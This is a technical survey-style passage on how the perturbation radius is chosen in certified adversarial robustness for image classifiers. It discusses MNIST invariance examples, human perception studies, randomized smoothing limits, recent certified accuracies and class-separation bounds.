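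A classifier that always agreed with people would have a certified accuracy of at most 12% at radius 0.4 on the 50 digits altered by hand. For 44 of these digits, the ball of that radius contains an image that most people read as another digit, so the classifier would have to change its answer inside the ball. If these digits are typical, a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4 is evidence that the model makes mistakes.

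The conventional radius of 0.3 has the same problem to a lesser degree. At this radius, a perfect classifier would have an error of at least 26% on digits like the handmade ones, yet the measured error of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was only 11%. Nobody in the study tried to alter digits at 0.1, so it gives no reason to think that radius is too large.

### How a model can be too robust and still pass its tests

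Such a model still does well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task to explain why. Two of the task's input values are essential. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign has no necessary connection to the label but happens to match it in 99% of the collected data.

A classifier that uses only the second value is right on 99% of the data. It also appears extremely robust, because no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 can flip the sign of that value, so its certified accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also 99%. But a change of just over ½ to the first value flips the correct label without changing the classifier's prediction. The label-preserving radius is ½, about half the radius at which the classifier has 99% certified accuracy.

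Real datasets can contain such features because the people who assemble them remove unusual examples. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is fairly predictive of whether the digit is an 8, and remains so under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although outside MNIST it should have little to do with the digit's identity. The test set has the same regularities as the training set, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

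Excessive invariance also shows up in models without certificates. On the ℓ∞ images at ε = 0.4 that people read as new digits, an undefended network matched the human label on 51%, a network adversarially trained at 0.3 on 16%, and Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, on 8%. At ε = 0.3 the rates were 33% for the undefended network and 0% for the adversarially trained one, but these are based on only about 20 images, since the other 80 or so had not changed label at that radius. Because even the undefended network did poorly, the results suggest that robust training worsens an existing weakness.

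When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often as the training radius rose. Even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. The argument about ε*(x) doesn't predict this, because it applies only once the ball reaches a different digit. Here a network trained to ignore small changes also ignores some larger ones that it shouldn't. The same researchers found that the desired robustness extends much less to larger changes. A network trained at 0.3 classified 92% of attacked images correctly at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

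Other experiments on MNIST gave similar results. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of the study, reports 38% accuracy for a robust classifier on ℓ0 examples of this kind, compared with 54% for a baseline. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested their own networks on 100 of the handmade digits. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 cut accuracy on these digits from 80.0% to 57.9%, while accuracy on ordinary test digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%.

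### Can training fix it?

One remedy for a model that relies on accidental regularities is to disrupt them during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly, then adds an ℓ∞ change of up to ε. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

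With data augmentation, high robust accuracy also became harder to reach as ε grew, which may be more useful for choosing a radius. This makes sense because a larger ε lets the attacker produce images that closely resemble other digits, while the training objective still uses the original label. A sharp fall in robust accuracy under augmentation could be a sign that ε is too large, but a similar fall could also occur at a radius that is only difficult for the training method.

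Rauter and colleagues added invariance examples to the training set. They had ten people label 500 automatically altered digits and took the most common answer for each. When they retrained an ordinary network on altered digits with labels assigned by the algorithm, its accuracy on normal test digits fell to 7.9%. Training on both kinds of adversarial example together, with human labels, gave 79% accuracy on sensitivity examples and 71% on invariance examples, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for ordinary adversarial training. The method therefore trades some robustness to sensitivity examples for more robustness to invariance examples, and it requires people to label the altered images.

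*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* takes a similar approach to photographs without asking people for labels. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) divide the images in a ball into those that keep their correct label and those that don't. One of their examples is a frog altered by up to 16/255 until it looks partly like a deer. Standard training would still use "frog" as the target for this image. Their method uses a mixture of the model's predictions for the original and for a more heavily altered version. For images that should keep their label, it generates attacks with a penalty for visible differences from the original, estimated with a learned measure of visual similarity.

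They report better robustness at 16/255 than earlier methods. With a standard method, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 had cut accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute this drop to the conflicting labels, but the larger radius could also have made training harder for other reasons. Their method is also partly circular because it uses the model's own predictions to estimate what people would see.

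Another option is to redefine adversarial changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label the same. Under this definition, a model makes no error if it switches its prediction from 3 to 5 when the digit becomes a 5. This is the right requirement, but a certifier can't check it without a description of where the correct label changes, and a full description would already be a perfect classifier.

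### The same distance, with and without a change of meaning

MNIST images are unusually simple, with so few strokes that a small edit can change the digit. With photographs, the difficulty is that changes of the same size can have very different effects. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly recognisable. In another, a change of length 22 turns a hermit crab into a strawberry.

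A change of length 19 spread evenly over an ordinary ImageNet input alters each colour value by about 0.05, or 12 brightness steps. A change of the same length can instead alter every colour value in a 37 by 37 pixel patch by 0.3. That patch covers less than 3% of the image, but it may contain the whole object. A classifier whose prediction is constant over the ball of radius 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch. If its prediction is constant only over a much smaller ball, it is not guaranteed to be robust to the noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any dataset with small objects will have this problem.

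A pair of pictures shows only that such changes exist. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured how common they are. The researchers created altered images by attacking neural networks, then tested whether the images also misled people. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

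Images altered to fool an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. But when the images were altered to fool a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at a perturbation norm of 30. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The researchers estimated that random noise with a norm of 30 leaves human recognition intact. Before this study, that stability had encouraged the assumption that people would be equally stable under any change of that size. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, but the study doesn't establish what people would answer with unlimited time.

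These lengths are far above the radii that anyone certifies on ImageNet. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' main results was 3.0, a tenth of 30. With the most effective network that Gaziv and colleagues used, a targeted change needed a length of about 9 to make more than 10% of people choose the intended category. Certificates with radii up to 3 therefore seem unlikely to cover many changes of meaning, except perhaps where the object that determines the label is tiny.

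The gap is narrower for ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. In other work they cite, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 models to resist changes of 32/255, a radius at which other researchers could turn images of one class into another.

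### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The usual radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is smaller, and researchers long assumed it was safe. Addepalli and colleagues judged from examples that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible, changes of 16/255 are a mixture, and changes of 32/255 often alter what people see. The 8/255 radius remains standard, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it the most common case for CIFAR.

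*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people spotted altered images most of the time at a radius of 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. This doesn't show that 8/255 exceeds the label-preserving radius, because people can notice that an image has been altered and still see the same object in it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 8/255, a record at the time. The attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one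 of the humans gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network, so the image seemed to show an object of another class. The rest were mostly ambiguous. Under the definition of ε*(x), an image that shows nothing recognisable doesn't count as a change of class, so only the first group, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, clearly fits.

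Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46% over the whole attacked test set, assuming that people would get all the other images right. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that they predicted separately by extrapolating how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computing power. They conclude that no amount of scaling would bring the benchmark score to 100%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

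The study's panel was small and possibly biased, since it consisted of three researchers from the team that proposed the explanation. CIFAR-10 images are also hard to read even without an attack. The judges were right about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of those as well. However, the count of invalid images may be too low, because the attack was designed only to fool the network. Someone trying to fool people, like the researcher with the MNIST image editor, might find more label changes within the same limit.

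Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, adds two examples. He attacked his own defence within 8/255 and asked a lecture audience to classify the resulting images from a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two selected images and an informal poll can't establish how often this happens, and Fort has an interest in the conclusion, since it would excuse some of his defence's failures. The note also documents a much larger mistake with the radius. Other researchers had reported that the defence had almost no robustness at 8/255, but a coding error had let their changes build up over successive rounds to as much as 160/255.

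According to these findings, the conventional CIFAR-10 radius is about as large as the images allow, but this has little effect on current certificates. The network of Gowal and colleagues had a certified error of 67.96% at 8/255, and even if all 727 images were impossible to certify correctly, they would account for only about 7 percentage points of that error. The choice of radius will matter more as certified accuracy approaches the human ceiling, because further gains would then have to come from images whose correct label changes inside the ball.

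Reducing ε removes the forced error, but it doesn't make a model classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 to generate 1,008 images on which pairs of the networks disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two answers for each image. On the images generated from its pairings, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

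The experiment doesn't test whether 4/255 is too large, because its images weren't confined to any ball around a photograph. Across 17 further robust networks, robust accuracy had no significant relationship with agreement with people, whereas on MNIST stronger robustness made agreement worse. The experiment does show that robustness within a small ball constrains a model's behaviour very little outside it. The opposite case, in which an image changes greatly but keeps its label, has received less study. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes of that kind.

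## When the radius is too small: guarantees that miss the changes that occur

An image can change a lot without changing its correct label, and a small ball excludes most of those changes. If ε is smaller than the radius an application requires, a model can have high certified accuracy even though many of the inputs it receives in use lie outside every certified ball. Readers can rarely tell from ε alone whether it is too small, because the amount of change it allows depends on the norm and on the number of values in an input. In the following examples, every input value ranges from 0 to 1.

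### A ball with one image in it

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With values scaled to [0, 1], two different images of the same size differ by at least 1/255 in some value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.003 around a stored image contains no other stored image. Any classifier, however fragile, is therefore trivially robust at this radius if only stored images count. A certifier must still cover every real-valued input in the ball, but none of those other inputs can come directly from an image file.

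Once the radius reaches 1/255, each channel value can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so the ball around a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains up to 3^150,528 images, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

This threshold applies only if the stored values reach the model unaltered. If the software first shrinks the photograph by averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels, changing one pixel by one step moves the model's input by only 1/16 of a step. A ball of radius 0.003 around that input can then contain the shrunken versions of many different photographs.

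### Converting between norms

Suppose k of an image's values each change by the same amount t. The Euclidean length of the change is √(k·t²), or t√k, so an ℓ2 ball of radius ε has room for a change of at most

$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

to each of them. If only one value changes, it can move by the full ε. If all d values change, each can move by only ε/√d. These are the two extremes, because any change δ satisfies

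$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The sum of the squares of a perturbation's d coordinates is at least the largest square and at most d times the largest square. An ℓ2 certificate of radius ε therefore implies an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε/√d, but not one of any larger radius.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by the same amount only up to 0.33/255, so the implied ℓ∞ ball contains no stored image except the original. Yet the same ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by 127/255, about half of the full range, if the others stay fixed.

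The ℓ2 ball does contain other stored images. Its radius is 127.5 brightness steps, so the squared changes can add up to about 16,256. An attacker could change 16,256 values (11% of the image) by one step each, or 1,806 values by three steps each. Changing every value by one step would produce an image outside the ball.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Largest change to any value | ℓ2 length |
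|---|---|---|
| One mid-grey pixel turns black | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Every value rises by one step | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/255 | about 4.6/255 | 1.52 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 |
| A 10 by 10 pixel patch turns from black to white | 1 | 17.3 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 |

All of these changes fall outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, including a single dead pixel in a mid-grey area, though none would normally alter what a photograph shows. Cohen and colleagues' pixel equivalents for radius 1.0 count individual colour values, and turning a whole pixel from black to white changes three of them.

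The same radius allows a much larger change to every pixel value when the image is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so raising each by one step (1/255) changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, well within a radius of 0.5.

### Noise outside the ball

The length of the noise in the table follows from the same formula. If each value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/255, the squared changes average 1/255², and their sum over 150,528 values is close to 150,528/255². The length is the square root of this sum, about 1.52. It hardly varies between noisy copies because there are so many values, and its standard deviation is only about 0.003. Practically every noisy copy is therefore outside a certificate of radius 0.5, at about three times that distance from the original, even though the typical value has moved by less than one step.

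Small ℓ∞ balls can also exclude this noise. On CIFAR-10, after rounding to whole steps of 1/255, about 38 of the 3,072 values would move by three steps or more, so the noisy image would lie outside a ball of the conventional radius 2/255. A ball of the other conventional radius, 8/255, would contain nearly every such image.

The model may still tolerate the noise. Take a linear classifier and an image exactly 0.5 from its decision boundary. Random noise is spread over all directions, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 1/255. To change the prediction, that component would have to be more than 127 standard deviations from its mean, which will not happen in practice. But if the classifier weights every value equally and the boundary lies in the direction of darker images, darkening the whole image by one step flips the prediction, even though this change has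 the same length as the noise. The certificate covers neither change, because both lie outside the ball.

Someone concerned only with random noise can add it to many test images and count the errors. Randomized smoothing already collects similar evidence when it takes a vote among the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image. With σ = 0.25, the noise it adds to a 224 by 224 image has a length of about 97, far greater than any radius it certifies. The vote measures how often the base classifier withstands that noise, and the certificate covers the worst change within a much smaller radius.

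### Why people choose small radii

Certified accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because any proof for a large ball also covers every smaller ball with the same centre. The most flattering radius to report is always the smallest. Larger radii also cost accuracy on unaltered inputs, and not evenly across classes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at increasing levels of noise:

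| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column leaves out the images that each classifier gets wrong, which makes the noisiest classifier look the most robust. If these images count as having a radius of zero, the average radius peaks near σ = 0.5 and then falls. Geometry explains the gap between classes. If other classes surround the region of one class, noise moves many copies of its images across the boundary, and the neighbouring classes win the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that such a region shrinks as σ grows, until it disappears.

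Bound propagation also reduces accuracy. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, described the accuracy of certified networks on unaltered images as too low for practical use. They attributed part of the loss to training every image at the same radius. Their method instead trains on each image at the largest radius the network can currently certify for it, up to a preset limit. On CIFAR-10, with accuracy on unaltered images held at 75%, this doubled the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the limit. Part of the loss therefore came from the training method, but even the better network certified only a small fraction of the intended radius on average.

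### The ceiling on smoothing radii

Smoothing also has a limit that no model can overcome, because it estimates probabilities from a finite sample. Suppose the base classifier assigns all n noisy copies to the same class. If its true probability of choosing that class were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lowest p that the procedure can't rule out, when it accepts a failure probability of α, is the one for which pⁿ = α. The largest radius it can certify is therefore

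$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and R_max is 3.81σ. Even a classifier that answers "cat" to everything can't be certified beyond that radius. More copies raise the limit very little. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies, so 24 million would take more than seven hours.

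Their summary of results also probably contains an error. It lists σ = 0.50 as the best setting for radius 2.0 on ImageNet, but by the formula, the largest radius they can certify at σ = 0.50 with their usual sample size is 1.91. The 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 presumably comes from the classifier with σ = 1.00.

Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but only as long as the base classifier can still recognise the image. A brightness increase of 0.1 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 38.8, and certifying a ball that contains it would require a σ of at least 10.2 with 100,000 noisy copies. Noise with that standard deviation, about ten times the full brightness range, would completely hide the photograph. An ℓ2 ball from Gaussian smoothing is therefore unsuitable at any feasible radius if brightness matters to the application.

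A small certified radius can also result from a loose calculation. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point to a persistent gap between the robustness that smoothing certifies and the robustness that smoothed models show in tests. One cause is the usual shortcut of treating every vote that doesn't go to the top class as a vote for a single rival. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the shortcut certifies nothing, because 45% is less than half. The full formula is

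$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. With σ = 0.5 it gives a radius of 0.29. In practice, though, the procedure has to bound many classes at once, and dividing the permitted failure probability among the thousand classes of ImageNet makes each bound looser. Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping the unlikely classes together. They also obtain larger radii by using limits on how fast the base classifier's scores can change.

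### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still concentrate on ℓ2 radii of 1.0 or less. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives certified accuracies for smoothed classifiers up to radius 0.75. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares several smoothing methods up to 1.0. The smoothing results below all use σ = 0.5 and base classifiers or denoisers that can handle noise.

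| Data and model | 0 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 60.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 47.6% | 41.1% | – |
| ImageNet, denoiser and vision transformer (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 59.4% | – | 55.2% | 51.6% | 48.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ensemble (Lin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 59.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% | – | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 63.7% | 58.6% | 53.0% | 40.7% | 29.6% | – |
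| CIFAR-10, ensemble (Lin and colleagues) | 68.8% | 64.7% | 60.1% | 48.4% | – | 29.5% |

The ResNet-50 keeps 56.1 of its 60.0 percentage points at radius 0.14, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. On a 224 by 224 image, this radius allows a uniform change of less than a tenth of a brightness step, or a one-step change to no more than about 1% of the values. Covering a one-step change to the whole image requires a radius of 1.52, which is larger than any of the ImageNet radii in the table.

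For Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet, the published figures that Zargarbashi and colleagues quote are for an even more modest target. The best is 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for the largest version of a 2026 network called LipNeXt. Wong and colleagues matched this ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the matching ℓ2 radius grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the equivalent radius would be seven times as large, or about 252/255. A radius of 36/255 is therefore a much weaker requirement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

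Lin and colleagues report much higher figures for their own method, including 83.4% at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The method runs the network once, approximates how noise would affect its scores, and then samples from the approximation instead of from noisy images. Its confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. Their results for ordinary smoothing give a more direct reason to doubt the figures. When they applied it to a network trained without noise, the kind their method uses, it certified a correct answer for only 8.4% of images even at radius zero. If the correct class wins more than half of the noisy votes on so few images, their method's figure of 85.4% at the same radius can't be a valid certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier.

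Certified radii are small for text as well. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics and certified it against edits to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Certified accuracy was 91.0% with no edits, 60.3% with three and 14.5% with five, which is fewer edits than it takes to add one short sentence.

### When cheaper certification stops at a radius

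Zargarbashi and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the computation that smoothing requires, and their results show how a technique can determine the radius. Their proxy certificate uses one noisy copy of each input instead of about 2,000. They approve a prediction if the classifier's confidence on that copy exceeds a threshold, which they set in advance using a few hundred unlabelled images. The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate's because any particular approval may be wrong. On average over future inputs, at most a chosen share α, usually 5%, will be approved even though a perturbation has changed the prediction.

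On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the proxy's certified accuracy was 48.5% at radius 0.14, against 56.1% for full smoothing, and 28.0% at radius 0.5, against 47.6%. In a test on attacked CIFAR-10 images, calibration failed from radius 0.75 onwards, so the proxy rejected every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the perturbed problem, but the size of the calibration set offers a more specific explanation. To allow for perturbations of size r, the method has to meet a stricter error rate on unaltered images:

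$$\alpha_r = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this rate is 1.6% at radius 0.25, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.083% at 0.75. To establish these rates, the method needs at least 1/α_r − 1 calibration images, or 62, 244 and about 1,200 respectively. Their calibration sets generally contained between 200 and 500 images. The formula also fits another of their CIFAR-10 tests, in which the proxy did work at radius 0.75 with α = 10%, where only about 370 images are needed.

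Full smoothing has no such barrier at 0.75, where it still certified a correct answer for 29.6% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a version of the proxy with heavier calibration reached 35.1% at that radius. If a developer used the basic proxy and reported results only up to 0.5, that cutoff would reflect a limit of the calibration procedure, but readers could easily mistake it for a judgement about which perturbations matter.

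### What a small ball is good for

Researchers can reply that a small certified radius is still useful because ordinary networks fail against very small changes. A certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rules out any attack, known or unknown, that alters one colour value by up to 127 steps, or a hundred values by up to 12 steps each. Cohen and colleagues also attacked an undefended network with the same architecture as their base classifier, which gave an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy. The certified accuracy of their smoothed classifiers was well above this limit. Since certified accuracy is a proven minimum, the smoothed classifiers must be more robust at those radii, even if the radii are too small for a particular use.

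Small radii can also help to compare two certified models, but the comparison may not hold at larger radii. In the results of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the ResNet-50 was 0.6 percentage points ahead of the vision transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but 1.6 points behind at radius 0.25 and 7.1 points behind at 0.75. (The transformer had the advantage of 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 2,000.) A comparison only at radii near zero would have shown almost no difference.

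A small radius is most useful as a screening test. If an attack changes a model's prediction within a small ball around an input, the model is not robust over any larger ball around that input, so the developer can reject it without settling on an exact radius. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is ready for use. If the certifier fails to prove robustness, the model may still be robust, because the certifier's bounds may be too loose.

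A small ball is enough for a guarantee about a real system if the changes that matter fit inside it. Suppose two programs decode the same image file and their outputs never differ by more than one brightness step in any value. An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 covers that difference, whereas an ℓ2 certificate would have to reach 1.52 on a 224 by 224 image. A radius that is tiny for a photograph can be large for an input with few values. For a model that takes five sensor readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows all five to be wrong by 22% of their range at once, which may be far more than the sensors' tolerances.

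## Class separation as an upper limit on the radius

A dataset's class separation is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. Half of this distance is an upper limit on the radius at which every example in the dataset could have a certificate for its own label. A computer can find the class separation from the labelled data, which is a faster substitute for asking people to judge altered images to learn how far a photograph can change before it shows something else.

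### Why the limit is half the distance

Take a dataset in which any two examples with different labels lie at least 2r apart, and a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest example. Let x be an example with label y, and let x′ be any input less than r away from it. For every example z with a different label, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x', z) \ge d(x, z) - d(x, x') > 2r - r = r.$$

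So x is closer to x′ than any such z is, and the nearest example to x′ has label y. The classifier is therefore correct at every example, and its prediction does not change at distances less than r from that example.

If two examples with different labels are exactly 2r apart, the point halfway between them lies in the ball of radius r around each. A classifier can give that point only one label, so at least one of the two examples cannot be certified for its own label at radius r, whatever the model or training method. The closest pair of examples with different labels sets the tightest such limit.

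For example, suppose the points at 0 and 1 on a line have label A, and the points at 4 and 6 have label B. The closest pair with different labels is 1 and 4, so the separation is 3 and r is 1.5. The nearest-neighbour classifier switches from A to B at 2.5, so the four points have critical epsilons of 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Its certified accuracy can be 100% at any ε below 1.5.

At ε = 2, the balls around 1 and 4 both contain everything from 2 to 3. The nearest-neighbour classifier fails at both points, so its certified accuracy drops to 50%. A classifier that switched at 3.1 would fail only at 4 and reach 75%, but no classifier can reach 100%. Raising ε above r therefore forces failures only among examples that have a differently labelled neighbour within 2ε. Just above r, there may be only one such failure in a dataset of 50,000.

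### Four image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used this reasoning in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to dispute the claim that robust classifiers must be less accurate. Their theorem applies to all inputs that could occur, not only collected examples. If every two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier that compares an input's distances to the complete classes is perfectly accurate and robust within r.

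To see whether real data might meet this condition, they took every image in four datasets and found the nearest training image with a different label, measured by ℓ∞ distance. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups a subset of ImageNet photographs into nine classes. The last two columns below are derived from their measurements.

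| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Half of that distance | Half the distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues report that the classes are separated by 3 to 7 times the usual radii. That range covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while on Restricted ImageNet the ratio is 36. These ratios use the full distance between classes, but the theorem's limit is half that distance, so the real margins are half as large. All four radii are still below the limit, though on SVHN the usual radius is two thirds of it. Differently labelled images were slightly farther apart between the test and training sets than within the training set, so the test images don't create a conflict at these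 radii either.

This shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not how to find one. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well, which would invalidate a benchmark result but is acceptable for showing that such a classifier exists. These networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without access to the test images, the best CIFAR-10 network in their main experiments kept 52%. An adversarially trained network had about 93% accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% on the test images, so much of the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

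The nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem in a more extreme form. It classifies the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, and its predictions are constant within 0.106 of each training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy on test images, using ℓ∞ distance, is 18.23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 78.92% on MNIST. (The paper's main text lists the corresponding error rates in a column headed "accuracy".) On CIFAR-10, the classifier therefore has a certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 on the training images but at most 18.23% on the test images.

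Park and colleagues point out that class separation measures only the distance to other classes. Classifying a new image correctly also requires a training image of its own class nearby, and in all five datasets they examined, some images of the same class differ by the full brightness range in at least one pixel value. They prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier would make no mistakes if images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, but none of the five datasets comes close to meeting that condition.

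### Other datasets and other norms

The limit varies a great deal between datasets. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the distance from each example to the nearest example of another class, so that they could judge whether a given perturbation is large. They did this under three norms for six datasets, including German traffic signs and smartphone recordings of human activities, with all values scaled to between 0 and 1.

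| Dataset | Input values | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Largest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Largest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 10.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 5.24 | 47.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 18.57 |
| Smartphone activity data | 561 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 4.29 |
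| Traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 19.54 |

CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs have the same image format, but the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes is nearly four times as large on CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues conclude that an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 looks reasonable for MNIST and is impossible for the traffic signs. Changing the norm can also change which dataset has the larger separation. Fashion-MNIST has a larger separation than CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ but a smaller one under ℓ2, partly because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values to add up.

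For CIFAR-10, they state that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.25, roughly the distance between the closest images of different classes. That threshold is too high by a factor of two, because the conflict begins when the balls around two such images first meet, at half the distance between them. In their sample, this is a radius of about 0.135. For the traffic signs it is 0.035, or 9/255, barely above the 8/255 that researchers commonly use on photographs of this size.

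The ℓ2 radius of 1.58 that Wong and colleagues used on MNIST is too large for any classifier to have a certificate for every training digit. Park and colleagues found two training digits of different classes only 2.398 apart, so the balls around them overlap at any radius above 1.20. Wong and colleagues had concluded from their own measurement that the balls around any two digits would not overlap at 1.58.

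### A test radius taken from the data

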